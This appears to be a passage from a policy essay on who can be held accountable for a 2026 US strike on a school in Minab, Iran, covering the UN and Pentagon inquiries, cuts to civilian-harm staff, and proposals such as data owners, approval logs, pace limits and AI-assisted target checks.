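Just Security asks whether officers knew the result of the first strike before they released the later missiles, or whether they had programmed all the missiles in advance with no reassessment. If they programmed them all in advance, one approval covered every explosion, and no one made another decision between the first missile and the one that hit the prayer room.

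### The UN mission's finding and the earlier legal view

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the Human Rights Council set up in 2022, published its report, A/HRC/63/61, on 17 September. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out both a stray missile and collateral damage from an attack on the base. According to Crust News, the mission called the school "clearly identifiable" and held that the failure to update the targeting database "went beyond mere negligence".

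Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, summarizes the Minab finding as a reckless failure of target verification. The mission also made a war-crime finding about a strike in Lamerd on the same day, which it said killed 22 civilians. Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

In March, by contrast, Just Security had concluded that the Minab strike probably broke the law of war but was unlikely to be a war crime, because nobody in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school.

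The disagreement is partly legal, because lawyers dispute whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague, took a position closer to the mission's in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*. It accepted that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argued that a gross failure to verify can be *evidence* of intent, knowledge or recklessness. In its view, the failure at Minab was so apparent and its result so foreseeable that the targeting staff could hardly deny having accepted the risk.

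This inference is weaker when many people share the work. If one officer had picked the target, checked it and fired, such an obvious mistake would suggest that he didn't care what he hit. At Minab, each person could have assumed that someone else had checked. A glaring failure by the whole organisation may consist of several smaller ones that seemed ordinary to the people involved. The inference therefore needs support from facts about particular people, and CNN's report of ignored warnings is the best candidate so far. Just Security's analysis, published four months before that report, had made an exception for evidence that commanders had received a specific warning.

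The mission's finding, as AP quotes it, concerns "the United States" rather than any one person, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. So the mission can be right about the country while Just Security is right that nobody known so far could be convicted.

The mission's decision to classify the crime as an indiscriminate attack is still a little awkward. Such an attack is normally one that isn't aimed at a specific military target, such as shelling a whole town, and the mission found that this one was aimed precisely at the school. Its case is stronger if firing at a building without finding out what it is doesn't count as aiming at a military target. Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

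The report is not legally binding, though AP notes that it could eventually support efforts to seek justice in international courts. A trial at the International Criminal Court is unlikely because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. The mission couldn't question the people who planned the strike. According to Shalev, it wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, mainly because the United States had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council over what it called anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism. A White House spokeswoman said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. As AP reports them, neither response addressed the evidence about the building.

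### The Pentagon inquiry

The Pentagon inquiry is the only one with access to the relevant people and records. OPB reported in March that it would include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. The Pentagon assigned the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. In principle, this is a reasonable forum in Bovens's sense, since the general could demand explanations and the armed forces could impose sanctions.

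According to KEYT, lawmakers say that the general submitted a first version of his report in April and that Central Command, whose own officers had built the target package, has held on to it since. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". An independent investigator does little for accountability if the organisation under investigation can decide when anyone reads the findings.

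A separate review of the intelligence also stalled. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays CNN's account that the military delayed it, while Crust News says that nobody ever ordered it. An official told CNN that Central Command had "locked down the investigation". Without that review, it would be difficult to establish why the label had survived for so long or what became of the 2019 note. The DIA's staff also had reason to avoid attention. KEYT cites a source who said that Hegseth and the White House were angry with the agency's leaders after press coverage of an analysis that undermined Trump's claims about how effective earlier strikes had been. The agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his post. The unwelcome analysis apparently did more harm to a career at the DIA than a label that reportedly led to more than 150 deaths.

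Congress is the other body that could question those involved, and its members have repeatedly asked for the findings, though a letter doesn't compel anyone to answer. Six Democratic senators demanded an explanation in March. In July, a group led by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand made a new demand (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and Schiff's office published a letter with 25 signatories that week.

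On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. It had been nearly finished for months. That is the latest report on the inquiry, and no sanction against anyone has become public. Central Command published its findings and announced the punishments less than seven months after Kunduz, but more than seven months after Minab, the families didn't even have an official statement of which country had fired the missiles.

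## Ways to make someone answerable for each input

The database entry for the school in Minab was out of date for about ten years, and it is still unclear whose job it was to correct it. Several proposals would settle who is responsible for each input before the next strike. Some help when nobody is to blame, and others when blame is spread among many people or hidden from outsiders.

### An owner for every input

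The simplest proposal is to assign a named person to every data source and model output. Each entry in a targeting database would show its owner and the date someone last checked it against new evidence. When an owner changed jobs, a successor would sign for the entries, including those overdue for a check. This mainly helps against dilution of responsibility, because someone who has signed for an entry can't easily treat it as the office's problem. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note about the Minab building would also have had someone to send it to.

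An owner with thousands of entries and no staff could become a scapegoat. An organisation can estimate this risk in advance. If checking an entry takes 15 minutes, one person could review 5,000 entries a year, which would take 1,250 hours or about 156 working days, but not 50,000. An owner with that many needs the power to keep entries off target lists by marking them as unverified. Most of the blame for the backlog would then belong to whoever refused to hire more people.

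Holland Michel recommends listing all the ways a tool and its users could fail, and asking of each failure, "With whom would the buck stop?" He also warns that involving people at more points can make it harder to work out who is responsible. An entry on that list with five owners could be worse than one with none, since each of the five might rely on the others.

Responsibility for model outputs is harder to assign because no person wrote them. Sienknecht suggests *proxy responsibility*, in which one actor takes responsibility for the decisions of another actor, or of an AI system, that cannot bear it. This addresses cases where no one would otherwise be responsible because a system did something nobody could have foreseen. For decisions about going to war, Sienknecht would give this role to an AI oversight body and argues that doing so would create the conditions for holding individuals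 responsible. Armed forces could assign the same role for targeting software.

But if the body can neither predict an output nor stop it, its members are another moral crumple zone. Holding them responsible is more defensible if they accept the role knowingly and can suspend the system, because they then control whether it runs. In Minab, such a body could have answered for letting Maven use labels without checking their age, if that is what happened, but not for the label itself, which was a human mistake.

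### Responsibility for the organisation's design

Thompson later proposed holding people responsible for how they design an organisation, as well as for what they do within it. This addresses voids that arise because nobody had the relevant duty. In the Minab case, it would direct attention to whoever left the 2019 note unconnected to the targeting data.

An organisation could give a current official the job of finding such flaws and require them to answer in writing whenever somebody reports one. An inquiry would then need to establish only what that official knew and did, rather than search for designers and perhaps find only more people who contributed. But this fails if a superior can abolish the job, and something close to that happened to the American programme for protecting civilians.

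### The American civilian-harm policy

The Pentagon's 2022 action plan, which followed the Kabul strike, had 133 actions under 11 objectives. In December 2023, the department turned it into standing policy with Instruction 3000.17, which assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for preventing and responding to civilian harm. Federal law requires such a policy, including a way for the public to submit allegations. It also requires a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon set up in 2023 for training and research. Fadel and Bowman (2026) explain in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* that specialists in the regional commands watched people going in and out of a building to judge whether it was, for example, a headquarters or a school.

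The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives and partly completed the rest. But the plan had its own problem of many hands, because many actions were assigned to every command and counted as complete only when all the commands had finished. The steering committee did not name the offices primarily responsible until December 2024, more than two years after the plan came out.

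The programme then shrank. Two senior officials proposed major changes in February 2025. By April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision, but the department had stopped paying for a new database on civilian harm and the steering committee no longer met. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (ProPublica, 2026) gives most of the staffing figures, and *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) gives those for the center.

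| Part of the programme | Staff before the cuts | Staff after the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Just under 200 (more than 150, according to NPR) | About two dozen |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command | 16 | 1 |

Hegseth polled his top commanders before most of the cuts, and none of them wanted to eliminate the programme. Central Command's leaders wrote that scaling it back would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". About a year later, their command hit the school. The cuts are an unusually clear case of responsibility for design because the people who made them had been warned in writing about the kind of error that followed.

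Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the administration lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force. A strike could then go ahead with fewer senior people answering for it.

The DoD Inspector General concluded in May 2026 that the department "may not comply" with its own instruction, and recommended a plan to ensure it obeyed the law. The under secretary for policy did not agree that the department needed one. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* goes further and treats the findings as proof of violations.

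A partial revival is possible. In April, the under secretary, Elbridge Colby, proposed a programme of 70 full-time staff, and the commanders endorsed it. On 31 August, Fadel and Bowman reported that Hegseth had not yet approved it. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that in September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting of a multinational group on protecting civilians at NATO headquarters, although it had co-founded the effort.

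### Records of what each approver saw

Another proposal would remedy concealment by recording which documents each person opened, which alerts appeared on their screen and how long they spent on each target. In the clinic case, the records would prove that the analyst never opened the folder. In Minab, they could show whether the approving officer had seen a warning about old intelligence.

Filler points out that an AI system can log the information it considered and the options it rejected, which makes its part in a decision easier to trace than a stressed person's judgement. The log is only evidence, and someone still has to answer for what it records.

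Filler also describes a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and procedural checks let leaders feel that violence was technically authorised rather than their own choice. A complete log could have the same effect if officers treat it as proof that they were careful.

The time an analyst spends on a target can show that they didn't read the folder, but not that they did. Four seconds is too short to read a long folder, but fifteen minutes shows only that it was open. If supervisors start to judge analysts by these times, analysts will learn to leave folders open. The pattern across a whole shift would be harder to disguise. If every analyst averages 20 seconds per target, the log is stronger evidence against the supervisor who set the pace than against any of them. Because the log can implicate supervisors, the command shouldn't hold the only copy.

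### Limits on pace

A limit on pace, such as a minimum time per target or a maximum number of approvals per shift, would help analysts catch some errors. It would also help against voids, because an analyst with fifteen minutes per target has less of an excuse for missing an error than one with four. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that AI leaves people less time to intervene and that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Defense One makes a similar argument about Minab, that Central Command acquired targets faster than it could verify them.

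The limit could apply only to fixed sites, to meet any objection from commanders that delay lets targets escape. With enough staff, it might not slow a campaign much. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the number of targets struck in the first month at 13,000, or about 430 a day. Checking a day's targets would take 14 analysts working eight-hour shifts if each target took 15 minutes, and about 160 if each took three hours. The larger number is roughly how many people the civilian-harm programme employed before the cuts.

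Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. This weakens the argument that the pace was worth its risks, though it doesn't prove that a slower campaign would have done better.

### Fresh checks for schools and hospitals

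A related rule would require staff to verify the target again before any attack on or near a school or hospital. In its simplest form, this rule would not have helped in Minab, because staff would have applied it only to buildings they knew to be schools. The rule has to cover every fixed target, or at least every building that nobody has compared with a recent picture.

Staff could also start with public maps, school websites and lists of hospitals, and check whether any of the places in them match a target's location. The school in Minab had a website. This method would miss a clinic that opened last week, but it doesn't depend on the target being labeled correctly.

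### Reviewers with separate information

Five checks of the same record can catch hardly more errors than one, so an additional reviewer needs separate information. The specialists in the commands sometimes worked this way. According to ProPublica, some acted as a "red team" that pushed back on strikes. A reviewer in a case like Minab needs both the information and the power to object, whereas the Dutch red card holder had only the power.

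The number of reviewers matters too. Sixteen specialists could do the 250 hours of work needed for a quick look at the first day's targets in about two working days, but one would need more than six weeks.

A second reviewer can make the first one careless, which would further dilute responsibility. An analyst who expects someone else to find her mistakes may not look at the evidence. One remedy is to have each reviewer record a judgement, and the evidence for it, before seeing anyone else's. A reviewer who works for the officer in charge of the strike may also hesitate to object, so someone outside that chain of command should decide the reviewer's promotions. These measures don't guarantee that the reviewer is right, but they give an inquiry two separate reasons to examine.

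### Whether an AI check is a safeguard or another hand

The additional reviewer could be a machine. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) suggests using AI to recognise symbols such as the red crescent and alert the people planning a strike. In the clinic case, this might have made up for the unopened folder. The paper also suggests software that compares the pictures behind a collateral damage estimate with newer ones. That might not have helped in Minab, where the school had been fenced off by 2016. Two pictures from the 2020s would have shown little change, so the software would have needed one from when the label was still correct.

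American forces already had some software of this kind. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites military experts who said that human reviewers normally check targets in the last day or two before a strike and send any anomalies for closer analysis by computer vision. It is unclear whether anyone requested that analysis for the school. This order seems backwards for catching outdated labels, because the software checks only buildings that a person already doubts. It would make more sense for software to compare every building with recent images and for people to examine the ones it flags.

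Central Command has reportedly moved in that direction. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven since the strike. The system can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity and follow stricter procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

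These changes address several of the reported failures in Minab. But Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. Unless a named person has to act on each alert and correct the record, the alert is no more useful than the 2019 note, and the same label can return in the next target package. Staff can also override alerts, as senior officials reportedly did before the Minab strike, though a log of who did so would at least make overrides harder to hide.

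Whether an AI check reduces errors depends partly on what people stop doing once they have it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong and analysts working alone miss 5 of them. Suppose also that analysts recognise every error the software flags, and that the software's mistakes are independent of theirs.

| What the AI check uses | Errors it flags | Wrong targets left if analysts still check everything | Wrong targets left if analysts check only flagged targets |
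|---|---|---|---|
| New images | 8 of 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Mostly the same old records | 2 of 10 | 4 | 8 |

The AI check is a safeguard when it uses new images, even if analysts become lazy. When it uses the old records, it helps a little if analysts keep checking targets as they did before, but if they rely on it, more wrong targets get through than with no software. The AI check is then one more contributor to the error. Its developers can blame the records, and the analyst can say that the screen showed no warning. She could not use that excuse under a rule that the absence of an alert never counts as verification.

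The Pentagon has shown some interest in using AI to save labour. Turse reports that the civilian protection center was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments while losing most of its staff. The assistant assesses civilian harm and may not check targets at all. But if nine people now use software to do work that forty people did before, the results are a poor test of whether AI adds protection.

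### State liability without fault

A state could also have to pay for civilian harm even if no one proves fault. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof calls such wrongs *war torts*, after torts, the civil wrongs, such as negligence, for which people can claim compensation. In 2016, she proposed holding states responsible for serious violations by autonomous weapons, even if no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. In 2022, she extended the idea to all civilian harm in armed conflict, including harm from lawful attacks.

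This lets the families receive money even if nobody deserves blame, but it leaves the gap in responsibility open. The state can't avoid paying by showing that every officer acted reasonably. Lawfare notes that the United States has for decades paid for such harm in some cases. Those payments depend on the government's goodwill, so victims have no claim they can enforce.

Under war torts, the families in Minab would not have to argue over whether the targeting staff's belief about the building was reasonable. They would still have to show whose missile it was, and the United States has not officially accepted that it was American. They would also need a court or claims commission with jurisdiction over the United States, and powerful states have little reason to create one.

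Even if they did, a state might treat compensation as an ordinary cost of war. The 1996 settlement for the Iranian airliner came to a little over $200,000 for each of the 290 people on board. At that rate, ignoring inflation, compensation for 156 deaths in Minab would cost about $33 million. The civilian-harm programme cost around $80 million a year before the cuts, so a government that looked only at the budget might prefer compensating the victims of one such strike a year to funding the programme. This is a good argument for higher payments and for keeping individual penalties, but not for paying the families nothing.

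### Compulsory, published investigations

All these proposals are weaker if the military can keep its findings to itself. The most direct remedy would be a law requiring an independent investigation, with a fixed deadline and a public version of the findings, whenever a strike reportedly kills more than a set number of civilians. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, also calls for a pause after grave harm.

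The command that carried out a strike has a lot of influence over whether anyone investigates it. Cooper told Congress in May that, of a few dozen allegations of civilian casualties in Iran, only the one about Minab matched an American strike. Sources told NPR's Bowman that scores of incidents deserved at least an initial review, though many of those strikes were probably Israeli. An automatic trigger would take the decision to investigate away from the command.

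Compulsory reporting has already had some effect. In late August, the Pentagon released an annual report acknowledging that American operations had killed 153 civilians in 2025. According to *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (2026), that count left dozens of victims unaccounted for. An annual total provides some transparency, but very little accountability because it doesn't show who decided what.

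The main objections are that publicity makes witnesses less candid and may expose secrets, and that a short deadline encourages simple accounts of complicated failures. An official made a version of the last argument to CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent. The official said Central Command had needed more time after receiving the Minab findings in April because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The large number of people involved had therefore become a reason to tell the public nothing.

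Investigators can answer this objection by publishing in stages. After an airliner crashes, international rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days, long before anyone has settled the causes. An American official told the AP, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school in Minab. Within weeks, the Pentagon could have published whose missile it was, what the label was and when the building became a school, and left blame for later.
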